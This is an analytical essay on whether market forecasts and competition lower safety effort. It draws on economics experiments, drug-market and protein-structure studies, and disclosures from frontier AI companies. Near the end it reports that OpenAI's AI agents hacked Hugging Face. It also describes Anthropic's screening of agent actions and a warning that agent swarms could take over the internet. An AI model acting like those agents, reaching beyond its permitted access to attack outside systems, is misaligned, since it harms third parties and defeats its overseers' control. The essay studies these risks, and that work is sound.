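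Companies may have responded because they feared falling behind, but they may also have taken rivals' purchases as evidence that robots are worth buying, which would make their decisions better informed. Fear should matter more where competition is stronger, yet the effect was, if anything, larger in markets with fewer competitors. The difference was too imprecise to be conclusive, though Cullen and colleagues take it as a sign that learning played some part.

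*Belief Updating and AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2025) has the best evidence that information changes what companies do as well as what they plan. The experiment began in June 2024. According to its registration, *Firms' AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2024), one group of German companies learned of studies that found large productivity gains from generative AI, and another learned how many companies in their industry had adopted AI. Both kinds of information raised companies' estimates of how much AI could improve productivity. A year later, companies were more likely to be using AI if the survey respondent had a lot of authority over decisions.

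That result supports the idea that Merritt's managers either lacked the power to act on the information or already knew it. The news about competitors also led companies that already used AI to cut their prices, and made companies that did not use it more optimistic about their business. Rivalry can therefore lead to cheaper products as well as faster adoption. However, the experiment was about adopting AI, not developing it, and a tax firm that installs a chatbot early creates very different risks from a laboratory that releases a new model early.

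### A race for 100 points

Fernández Domingos and Han had pairs of people play companies racing to develop a technology. Each race lasted at least five rounds, after which every further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the average was nine rounds. The player who had advanced furthest by the end received 100 points, and tied players split them. Unsafe moves were faster and also earned more points immediately, for example 2.4 instead of 1 when the rival played safe.

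A player who won or tied could still lose everything. The chance of this was the player's share of unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum risk, which the researchers set at 10, 60 or 90 percent. The table shows a player's expected earnings in a nine-round race against a rival who always played safe.

| Player's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine safe moves | 59 points | 59 points | 59 points |
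| One unsafe move, eight safe | 109 points | 103 points | 99 points |
| Nine unsafe moves | 109 points | 49 points | 12 points |

A player can beat a safe rival by making one unsafe move, which is worth the risk at every level. If both players make one, they tie again, and at the highest risk level each can expect only about 54 points. Either could then win by making a second unsafe move. Players therefore gain by being slightly less careful than their rivals, as in many models of technology races.

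Fernández Domingos and Han predicted, in a plan they registered beforehand, that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60. They found no difference. This may be partly because one unsafe move in nine carries a risk of 10 percent at the higher maximum and about 7 percent at the lower. But players chose the unsafe move often, even when choosing it every time would have meant a 90 percent chance of losing everything after winning. The researchers had also predicted that people's attitudes to risk, measured by a separate choice between gambles, would influence how often they made unsafe moves, and the data did not support this either.

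The researchers found more unsafe moves when the maximum risk was 10 percent. They added that version after seeing early results and recruited its players later, so the comparison isn't fully random. It is still plausible that people take more risks when the risks are small.

The other findings come from unplanned analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. A player's odds of making an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high after a rival had made one. The effect was weaker and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance in a different type of statistical model, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others. Copying an unsafe rival is sensible in this game, because a player who stays safe against one almost always loses.

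The evidence for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe development is less consistent. When Fernández Domingos and Han simply added race position to their analysis, players who were further ahead made slightly more unsafe moves, though the difference could be chance. In a more detailed analysis, however, after rounds in which both players had played safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter, a result that was barely statistically significant. After rounds in which only the leader had played unsafe, a bigger lead again went with slightly more unsafe moves.

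The experiment did not randomly assign the rival's behaviour or the players' positions, so these patterns can't establish cause. A player's lead depends on earlier choices, and the habits behind those choices may also affect the next one. Matching people with a computer that made unsafe moves at random would solve this problem. The participants were online volunteers, 44 percent of them from South Africa. They could harm only their own earnings, whereas a company's accident can hurt outsiders.

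### A bigger prize or a more contested one

The prize in the game was always 100 points, but earlier contest experiments come a little closer to testing the effect of a larger forecast. Fernández Domingos and Han summarise several in which people often took greater risks when they had a low chance of winning or when the winner took more of the reward. The results also varied with people's gender, their current standing and whether they had won before.

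Those findings concern how much of the reward is contested, not its total size, and the two can have opposite effects. In the same game, if the maximum risk is 90 percent and the rival always plays safe, one unsafe move raises a player's expected earnings by about 40 points. Doubling the prize to 200 points and giving it all to the winner would increase that gain to about 80 points. Keeping the 100-point prize and promising each player another 50 points whoever won would reduce the gain to about 35, because an unsafe move would put those extra points at risk too.

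An experiment with these three versions would test a central disagreement in the theory. Players who respond to the headline size of the market would take more risks in both of the larger versions, while players who respond to the incentives would do so only when the winner takes everything. The experiment could also measure how much people care about harm to others when the stakes rise, if each unsafe move endangered the rival's earnings.

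### Investors, officials and developers

None of these researchers tested the people whose decisions matter most to the argument about forecasts and safety. It is hard to find published experiments in which researchers showed professional investors or officials a trillion-dollar AI forecast. Evidence on voters is indirect. Brüll and colleagues cite a study by Jeffrey, in which the way people talked about automation affected which policies others preferred. They also cite one by Golin and Rauh, in which information about automation increased support for redistribution. Neither result shows whether a growth forecast makes voters want lighter safety rules.

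The experiments don't test "race" language either. Every participant in the game by Fernández Domingos and Han competed as a company in a race, so there was no comparison group that faced the same payoffs without the race language. Researchers could easily add one. They could also give officials identical evidence about a safety rule and tell only some of them that China was about to overtake their country.

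Developers are harder to study because there are so few of them. A handful of executives at each of the largest technology companies approve the spending on data centres, and an average across 2,000 managers is weak evidence of how those executives think. A forecast with no effect on 99 percent of people could still matter a great deal if it influenced one of these executives, and no survey experiment is likely to recruit enough of them to detect that.

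Ehrgott, Hottenrott and Lergetporer (2025), in *Firms’ Reactions to Information about Workers’ AI Acceptance*, registered a trial with up to 4,000 German companies. They planned to tell half of the managers how workers in their industry feel about AI, ask what share of revenue their company intends to invest in it, and later match the answers with records of actual use. The same design would work with a market forecast in place of the workers' opinions.

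A brokerage could send a new estimate of the robot market to a random half of its customers and compare what the two halves bought over the next month. That would test, with real money, whether published forecasts affect funding. Testing whether they affect safety would require people who decide when to release a product. Researchers could give engineers and product managers the same list of unresolved faults, vary only the forecast size of the market, and ask how many more weeks of testing they would approve.

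## What data from drug development and biology show

Survey experiments rarely include the people who decide what to develop and when it is ready. Biomedical records cover these people's work, because American regulators log every drug approval and biologists deposit their results in public archives. Economists have used these records to study whether higher expected sales lead to more research, and whether people pursuing a valuable result work less carefully.

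### Separating demand from scientific opportunity

A scientific advance can increase both drug research and drug sales, so economists who want to isolate the market's effect on research look for changes in expected sales that are unrelated to scientific advances.

Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used the ageing of the American baby boom generation to study how market size affects drug innovation. Over about 30 years, the market shrank for drugs that young people mostly take and grew for those that middle-aged people take. Births decades earlier caused this shift, so laboratory discoveries can't explain it. They estimated how much people of each age used each category of drug, kept that pattern fixed, and let only population and incomes change. They called the result "potential market size", which measures likely sales and is much narrower than economic potential.

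Each 1 percent increase in potential market size led to about 4 percent more new drugs, excluding generics. The increase was 4 to 6 percent for drugs with an active ingredient never before sold in the United States. These effects are more plausible than they look because actual sales also grew by about 4 percent for each 1 percent increase in potential market size, so the number of new drugs grew roughly one-for-one with actual sales. That last estimate is less certain than the others because new drugs themselves raise sales.

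Acemoglu and Linn found that approvals of drugs with new ingredients responded most to the size of the market in the same year and five years later. Because a new drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to get from research to approval, they concluded that companies respond to expected changes in a market 10 to 20 years ahead. This is good evidence that companies act on long-range forecasts, but the forecasts in this case were of population, which are unusually reliable because everyone who will be 60 in 20 years is already 40. Forecasts of humanoid robot sales in 2050 can't rely on a similar count of future buyers.

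*Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (Finkelstein, 2004) examines three sudden changes in American vaccine policy. In 1991 the Centers for Disease Control recommended that all infants receive a hepatitis B vaccine. In 1993 Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, began paying for flu vaccination. A compensation fund announced in 1986 protected the makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits over side effects. Officials wanted more people to use existing vaccines, but the policies also raised the profit a company could expect from developing a better one.

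Finkelstein compared the affected diseases with 26 others, such as malaria and hepatitis A, to allow for general progress in vaccine science. Before the policies, companies started about 0.5 clinical trials a year for each affected disease. The policies added 1.2 to 1.3 a year, about two and a half times the starting number. The number of trials hadn't begun to rise before the policies, so officials were probably not reacting to a technical breakthrough. Nearly all of the increase was in vaccines against flu, hepatitis B, whooping cough, and diphtheria and tetanus, with little change for polio and measles.

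For the hepatitis B and flu policies, Finkelstein calculated that each extra dollar of expected annual sales led companies to spend about 6 cents more a year on trials. Approvals of new vaccines rose only after a policy had been in place for seven years or more. She found no clear effect on animal testing or patents, so higher expected sales may mostly have moved existing ideas into human trials. She judged the extra research socially wasteful for most of the diseases, because new vaccines mainly took sales from existing ones.

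The compensation fund, which is paid for by a tax on vaccines, moved the cost of injuries away from manufacturers. Companies then ran more trials of some of these vaccines. Some of this extra research was probably aimed at safety, because companies still needed regulators' approval and an improved vaccine may have fewer side effects. Protection from lawsuits could have a very different effect in an industry where companies can sell products without running trials.

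### How much research a larger market attracts

Economists summarise these effects as an elasticity, the percentage change in new drugs for each 1 percent change in expected sales. Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014), in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, estimated an elasticity of 0.23. On average, each new drug required $2.5 billion of additional revenue. This is plausible because making and distributing drugs costs about half of revenue, and the remaining $1.25 billion is a little more than the $800 million to $1 billion that accounting studies of the time estimated it cost to develop a drug.

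The highest estimate, an elasticity of about 2.8, comes from a study of Medicare Part D, which extended the programme to prescription drugs that people take at home. The Healthcare Economist blog quotes this figure. If expected sales rose by 10 percent, the number of new drugs would rise by about 2 percent on the lowest of these estimates, 10 percent on Acemoglu and Linn's one-for-one figure, and 31 percent on the highest. Most estimates of the long-run elasticity are between 0.25 and 1.5.

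Some of the variation probably comes from what researchers count. A company can respond to a larger market fairly cheaply by testing an existing drug on a new group of patients, while developing a new active ingredient is expensive and often fails. Researchers who count only new ingredients could find a smaller response, although Acemoglu and Linn didn't. A larger market may also attract less valuable drugs, in which case health benefits would grow more slowly than the number of approvals.

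The response to a published forecast also depends on how many people believe it. In the earlier example, an investor who gives a tenfold forecast a 10 percent chance of being right expects a market 1.9 times the size of their own estimate. That increase would lead to about 16 percent more new products with an elasticity of 0.23, and 90 percent more with an elasticity of 1. Even the smaller response would be significant in an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

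Research follows expected demand even though analysts' forecasts for individual drugs are often more than 40 percent too high or too low, as described earlier. These studies support only the link between expected sales and research. They don't show whether companies rush projects when they expect higher sales. A company could respond to a larger market by hiring more scientists and giving each project as much time as before.

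### Rushing the most important proteins

Some of the best evidence on how carefully scientists work comes from structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Drug designers use these shapes to find places where a drug could attach. To determine a protein's shape, scientists usually grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it, and build a computer model that fits the resulting pattern. They can keep improving the crystal and the model for months, and they decide when the result is good enough to publish.

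Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, tested whether scientists determine protein structures less carefully when the protein is more important. They used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that records when a team collected its X-ray data and when it deposited the finished structure. Their main sample was 20,434 structures, each the first in the archive for its protein.

The archive also calculates or checks several measures of quality, so scientists can't exaggerate them. Hill and Stein combined three of these measures. The first is resolution, which is similar to sharpness in a photograph. The second is how well the model predicts data that the scientists set aside while building it. The third is the share of the protein's building blocks that the model places at physically unlikely angles. These measure how well scientists did the work, regardless of how interesting the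 protein is.

Hill and Stein also needed to measure how valuable each structure looked before anyone had solved it, so they predicted how often other researchers would cite it in its first three years. They based the predictions on facts that scientists would have known at the start, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from, the gene that produces it and the number of earlier papers about it. The predictions explained only about 18 percent of the variation in citations, so the measure is rough.

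Hill and Stein compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. The high-potential structures were about 60 percent more likely to be in a race, which they defined as a second team having already deposited the same structure when the first team's became public. Scientists finished the high-potential structures about two and a half months sooner. The quality of these structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower, so the average one was worse than about three quarters of the low-potential structures.

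### Why a more valuable result can lead to worse work

In Hill and Stein's model, a scientist who has started a project decides how long to work on it before publishing. Leaving out the cost of waiting for the reward, her expected credit is

P × Q × [πa + (1 − π)b]

P is the project's potential and Q is the quality of the work, which improves with time. π is the chance of finishing first, which falls the longer the researcher waits if a rival is working on the same protein. The first team to finish receives share a of the credit, and the second receives a smaller share, b.

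Suppose a scientist has a project worth 100 points at full quality. She could publish now at 80 percent quality and earn 80 points, or wait three months and earn 90 points at 90 percent quality. If a rival finishes first, her credit for waiting falls to 40 percent of that, or 36 points. With no rival, she should wait. But if there is a 25 percent chance that a rival finishes during those three months, waiting earns an average of 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 36 = 76.5 points, so she should publish now.

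If the project were worth 1,000 points, both figures would be ten times larger and her choice would be the same. In this model, scientists hurry on high-potential projects only because those projects attract more rivals. If companies behaved the same way, a trillion-dollar forecast could reduce care by drawing new competitors into the market, even if it did not directly change how long each company wanted to spend on testing.

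### Scientists who weren't racing

Important proteins might be harder to work on, which would lower quality even if nobody hurried. In one of several tests of this, Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of the molecule, a good predictor of difficulty, and the difference in quality shrank by only about 10 percent. Individual senior scientists also produced lower-quality work on their high-potential projects than on their other projects, so careless scientists choosing important proteins can't explain the whole pattern.

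The most convincing test compares ordinary scientists with structural genomics groups, which are publicly funded teams set up to determine the structures of a wide range of proteins. These groups have less reason to worry about being first, and they published papers on 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other scientists. If important proteins were simply harder to work on, the quality of the genomics groups' work should have fallen just as steeply as the proteins' potential rose, but it did not.

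In the genomics groups, high-potential structures were about 0.26 standard deviations lower in quality than low-potential ones, compared with about 0.65 for other scientists. The difference, about 0.4, is Hill and Stein's main estimate of the effect of competition. It probably understates the effect, since some people in the genomics groups may also have cared about being first. The genomics groups spent slightly longer on high-potential proteins than on low-potential ones, while the other scientists spent less time on them.

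This comparison is sound only if the two groups chose similar kinds of important protein. The estimate would be too high if the genomics groups tended to leave the most difficult ones to other scientists. The genomics groups' proteins were simpler on average, although adjusting for size made little difference to the result. Human proteins attract more competition because of their medical uses but are, if anything, slightly simpler, so Hill and Stein also compared them with proteins from other organisms.

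They then ran a survey experiment on 309 structural biologists. The biologists thought a rival team was more likely to exist if the survey described their project as suitable for a top journal (72 percent) than for a medium-ranked one (57 percent). In a separate question, some biologists heard that another team was almost certainly working on a similar project, and others heard that this was unlikely. The table shows the results of all these approaches.

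| Comparison | Time to finish | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| High-potential and low-potential structures | 2.5 months sooner | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
| The same, after subtracting the pattern in the genomics groups | More than 4 months sooner | 0.4 standard deviations lower |
| Human and other proteins | About 2 months sooner | 0.2 standard deviations lower |
| Survey: a rival is almost certain or unlikely | 11 months, not 17 | 3.4% lower score for planned checks |

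In the survey, scientists facing a rival planned to finish a third sooner but to cut their checks by only a few percent. They planned to cut more demanding checks, such as repeating the main experiment or running extra ones, by 5 to 10 percent. This could mean that most of the time saved comes from working harder or putting off other projects, or that scientists don't like to admit they would skip checks. The archive shows that the finished work was worse.

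Only about a tenth of the structural biologists whom Hill and Stein contacted completed the survey. They also surveyed scientists in other fields, from ecology to optics, and received 8,237 responses in total. Scientists in every field said they would finish sooner if they had a rival, and in nearly every field they also planned fewer checks. But a project's potential raised the expected chance of a rival much more in structural biology than elsewhere, so its full effect on quality is probably smaller in other fields.

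### What the repairs cost

Lower quality matters in practice because designing a drug around a protein requires a fairly precise structure. By one published standard, about 35 percent of the ordinary scientists' structures in the sample had too poor a resolution for this. Other teams later deposited better structures, and when Hill and Stein used the best one available for each protein, the quality loss from racing was about three quarters smaller.

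Improving a structure usually means growing a new crystal and starting again, and the first improved version appeared after an average of 3.1 years. Hill and Stein counted between 18,963 and 54,816 repeat structures, depending on how strictly they defined an improvement. They estimated that each cost $80,000 to $160,000, for a total of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since the archive began in 1971. At their preferred estimate of $120,000 each, the total is $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion. For comparison, the Human Genome Project, which mapped human DNA, cost about $3 billion.

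The top of the range overstates the cost of repeat work caused by racing because it counts every repeat structure as a result of hurrying. Better equipment would have led scientists to redo some old work anyway. But the total leaves out drugs that companies developed later because they had to wait for a good structure. It also leaves out the benefits of competition, such as getting a first, rough structure sooner, so it doesn't show whether competition is harmful overall.

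Structural biologists once avoided these races through an informal custom. When a team announced that it had grown a crystal of a protein, others would leave that protein alone, so the team could take its time building the model. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarce. Some journals now promise to treat a paper from a team that came second as fairly as if the team had been first. This reduces the reward for hurrying but doesn't limit how many teams can work on a problem.

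### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Regulators can also face time pressure. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return has promised faster decisions. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. By 2008 the FDA's targets were to decide on 90 percent of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs, though no law required it to meet these deadlines.

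Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied drugs that the FDA approved shortly before these deadlines. The Harvard Gazette (2008) reports that such drugs were more likely to leave the market later for safety reasons, need manufacturing changes or receive new warnings. In the original study, 14 percent of drugs approved near a deadline, compared with 3 percent of others, were later withdrawn for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most prominent kind on American drug labels.

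The FDA objected, and Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that the agency was preparing a rebuttal. Carpenter later admitted that the researchers had missed four or five black box warnings, but said the FDA's own records had also left some out. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 percent of 226 others. Carpenter published the raw data so that others could check it.

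The corrected percentages amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. By a simple calculation, the gap of ten percentage points could plausibly be between two and 18. The link remained after the correction, but the ratio between the groups fell from nearly five to three because of a handful of warnings.

The bigger uncertainty is why drugs approved just before a deadline had more problems. Reviewers can approve a straightforward drug early, while one with worrying data may take them right up to the deadline. Such drugs would probably have had more problems whatever the schedule. If this were the whole explanation, drugs approved well after a deadline should have had at least as many problems, but we can't tell whether they did because all 226 other drugs are grouped into a single figure. Carpenter thinks reviewers rushed to meet the deadline, which is plausible but harder to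 prove than the pattern itself.

The study concerns the last step in the chain, from speed to harm. The pressure on regulators came from an agreed schedule, so the study isn't evidence that large markets make them careless. Faster reviews also got useful drugs to patients sooner, so counting warnings and withdrawals doesn't show whether the harm to some patients was greater than the gain to others.

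### What carries over to AI and robotics

The market-size studies measure responses to real changes in demand. Companies could look up how many people would reach middle age, or read about a policy of vaccinating every infant. A consultancy's estimate of economic potential is much less certain, and many managers already know it or ignore it, as Merritt's experiment with videos suggests. The drug studies are therefore weak evidence about the effect of publishing a forecast, though they are better evidence about what happens once companies believe one.

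The results are also harder to apply to AI because it develops so quickly. Acemoglu and Linn's basic model implies that companies shouldn't invest long before a market grows, because a rival will have improved on their product by then. Drug companies invest early anyway, probably because research takes so long and patents protect the result. An AI model may be out of date within a year, so a forecast for 2040 gives its developer little reason to release it this month. The forecast matters more for data centres and robot factories, which take longer to pay off.

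The market-size studies are a particularly weak guide to safety effort because drugs are regulated. A drug company that expects higher sales still has to run trials, because it needs approval before it can sell a drug. More investment in drugs therefore almost automatically includes more safety testing. Most AI developers have no such requirement, so they can spend a larger budget entirely on making the product more capable.

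For the same reason, Hill and Stein's biologists resemble AI developers more than drug companies do. They work in secret, decide for themselves when to publish, and gain more by finishing first. Hill and Stein think their results should apply in fields where people agree on which projects are valuable, losing a race is a serious setback, and careful work takes time. Published forecasts could strengthen the first condition by leading many companies to pursue the same product. This may help explain why China has so many humanoid robot makers, although state support is also a reason.

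The archive published objective quality scores for every structure, and quality still fell. The safety of an AI system is much harder to score, so customers and investors would be less likely to notice a company cutting back on testing. That makes Hill and Stein's result a stronger warning for AI than for biology, at least about the direction of the effect.

The size of the effect may differ for companies. A biologist loses little by publishing a low-quality structure, because it usually gets cited anyway and nobody gets hurt. A company can lose sales if it harms its own customers, so in those cases the fall of 0.4 standard deviations probably overstates how much it would let quality drop. When the harm falls on strangers, the company's incentives are more like the biologist's. The comparison also doesn't measure how serious those harms would be. Another team can redo a bad structure for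 about $120,000, while some accidents can't be undone.

Robotics falls between drugs and software. A robot maker has to pay for factories before it has sales, so expected demand should affect investment much as it does for drugs. Some robots, such as those for surgery, need approval before sale, while others only have to meet general safety standards. An injury from a robot is also easier to see and trace to its maker than harm from a chatbot's bad answer, which should make rushing riskier for the maker.

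None of these studies follows one change in expected sales all the way to safety, but drug records would make that possible. Researchers could take the drug categories whose markets grew because the population aged, and check whether new drugs in those categories later had more black box warnings or withdrawals than new drugs in shrinking categories. If they did, that would be strong evidence that higher expected sales can lead to less safe products, because it would have happened despite compulsory trials. If they did not, compulsory trials might be the reason, so the result would be weak evidence about products that companies can sell without such trials.

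## Safety effort at frontier AI companies

AI developers face no compulsory trials like those for drugs, so most decide for themselves how much safety work to do and how much of it to describe. Outsiders can try to measure this effort in several ways, but a company can improve its result on each measure without becoming safer.

| Measure | What it would show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of computing power spent on safety | Whether safety work keeps up as research budgets grow | Some safety work needs people more than computers, and the company decides what counts |
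| Share of staff working on safety | Work that uses little computing power | Companies can relabel jobs, and AI now does much of the research |
| Time spent testing before release | Whether competition shortens the checks | Better tools can do the same checks faster |
| Conditions in a safety policy | What would make the company stop | The company can rewrite them |

### Six percent or twelve

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures. Its 17 September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, proposes that developers report how much AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee AI agents and how they divide their computing power.

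About 6 percent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development in a single week, 13 to 20 July, went to safety research, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The total excludes computing power used to answer customers' requests.

A second figure, about 12 percent, is the safety share of only the research that AI itself carried out. Suppose Anthropic used 1,000 units of computing power for research that week, 60 of them for safety. If AI-driven work took 200 units, 24 of those went to safety. The other 36 came from the remaining 800 units, a share of 4.5 percent. Large training runs, which use a great deal of computing power and mostly make models more capable, could explain why the overall share is lower.

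Anthropic's figure of 6 to 12 percent is a share of research computing only, and it leaves out the computing power that runs safety classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous use. Ghaffary's news article *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* described the figure more broadly, as the share of the company's computing resources going to safety monitoring.

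Anthropic calls the figures conservative. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the company counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that, according to the company, some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing. Both are fair reasons to think that 6 percent understates the effort. The larger problem is that the figures cover only one week, so they cannot show whether competition has reduced the share. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it was 3 percent or 15 percent a year earlier.

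About 30,000 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August. Software screened every action before it was carried out and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. Other software checked finished work and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which around 50 went to human reviewers. If a person spends an hour on each, that is little more than one full-time job. AI therefore does most of the checking of AI at Anthropic, and a count of safety staff would miss that work.

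Companies would also have an incentive to misreport if what they were allowed to do ever depended on these numbers. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every computing job, with its purpose and the chips it used, for auditors to check. They argue that a basic version would be too easy to game, and that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6 percent. That error would matter little for their purpose, because the slowdown in their example cuts capability research from 66 to 20 percent of a company's computing power. But if the error is six percentage points of total computing power, it is as large as the whole safety share Anthropic reported.

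### What Anthropic told investors

In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that accept fewer limits. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* quotes this warning and reports that more than 80 percent of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) describes an earlier draft, in which the company said new models drive customers' usage and therefore its revenue. The company called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development".

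The 80 percent shows only that customers move to new models quickly, not how much revenue Anthropic would lose by releasing models more slowly. If Anthropic had released nothing for six months, many customers would have kept paying for older models, and the loss would have depended on what competitors were selling.

The third quarter of 2026 gives a rough idea of that loss. thezvi attributes Anthropic's slower growth partly to a period when its models compared less well with OpenAI's. Revenue in the previous quarter was about $11.6 billion, so a delay that cut growth by ten percentage points would cost the company about $1.2 billion. Anthropic was also short of computing capacity, so model quality can explain only part of the slowdown.

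Investors' expectations add to the pressure. According to the Swedish business site Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, the valuation of over $2 trillion that Anthropic's owners hoped for rested on a forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion in revenue in 2028, nearly three times the third quarter's annualized revenue. If new models bring in most of the money, Anthropic can hardly meet the forecast without releasing more of them. This is the closest the public record comes to connecting a forecast with a release schedule. That forecast covers only the company's own revenue, a much narrower number than the $40 trillion of knowledge work in the prospectus.

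Anthropic's shareholders have little formal power to demand faster releases. A single special share gives the founders, as a group, 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, however many shares the company sells to the public. Investors who want faster releases can sell their shares or refuse to buy more, which matters because the company has large computing bills, but they can't vote the founders out.

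In the draft, Anthropic called its safety work "resource-intensive" and said it had to divide limited funds among computing power, expensive staff and safety. It described the returns on safety spending as unclear and did not say how much it spent. In the filed version, it said its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports.

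Risk sections are hard to interpret as evidence, because a company can be sued for leaving out a risk but loses little by listing too many. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common. The State of AI argues that Anthropic risked little by warning about extinction when the warnings helped its brand, but that a prospectus makes them a legal statement to investors. Both points are right. The wording is good evidence that managers see a conflict between safety and speed, but it doesn't show that they have cut any particular test.

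The number of pages about risk is an even weaker measure of safety effort. Anthropic gave 93 of its 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 for SpaceX, but thezvi, who read the text closely, thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Safety policies are better evidence, because companies record the changes and sometimes explain them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, and to not training or deploying a model without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced those commitments with a list of measures it plans to take alone and a more demanding list that it recommends to the whole industry but "cannot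 commit to following" unilaterally.

Anthropic gave competition as the reason. If one careful developer paused while others carried on, it wrote, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, by itbb, reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". The same month, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion.

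What remains is a set of commitments that depend on rivals.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, for as long as it keeps a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained the risk | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does |
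| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic's commitments to delay cover only "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost or have doubled the pace of AI progress. The commitments don't cover a close race against a careless competitor, the case that worries theorists most, but Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in that situation. If its main argument for going ahead is that other companies' systems are as dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors, must approve.

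This is the clearest documented case of a frontier company loosening a safety commitment because of competition. Anthropic gave that explanation itself in a formal document, even though it was unflattering. But a promise to pause is only one part of safety effort. The same revision added regular public risk reports and a published list of safety goals, so Anthropic may have done more safety work afterwards while promising less. The revision is also evidence only that rivalry affects safety commitments, since Anthropic did not mention the size of the market.

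The International AI Safety Report warns that careful firms risk losing market share. The warning is credible because a large international group of experts wrote it, but their agreement that this incentive exists does not show how strongly companies respond to it. Measuring the response would require yearly figures on safety spending and testing from several developers, and Anthropic's figures cover one week.

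### How often companies test

There is less evidence about testing time. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments of a model from three months' worth of improvements to six, though large increases in computing power could still trigger one sooner. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had led its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. This is plausible, because a company that tests half as often can spend longer on each test. Anthropic also replaced a rule that set aside 1 percent of computing power for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities with a general requirement to try as hard as a likely attacker would.

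Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months instead of with each new model. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. When the policy requires outside reviewers, they have 30 days to comment and may finish after the board has seen the report.

A fixed interval becomes less protective as development speeds up. Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to a November analysis by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. At that rate, six months brings as much change as a year used to. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR internal data and let it interview Anthropic researchers, but redacted much of the published report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that details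 of what drove the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

METR's figure is close to Anthropic's threshold for highly capable models. One way to cross the threshold is if progress reaches twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, automated research is a likely cause, and progress seems set to accelerate further. METR compared the pace with that of a year earlier, so its finding doesn't show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. If it has, the commitments in the table now apply.

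### September 2026

The conflict between caution and competition became public over a few weeks. In early September OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some training after its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a start-up that hosts AI models. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". He told *The Wall Street Journal* that the company's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving ahead.

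On 12 September, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought the pause some people proposed in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He wrote that even one or two extra years now could greatly reduce the risk.

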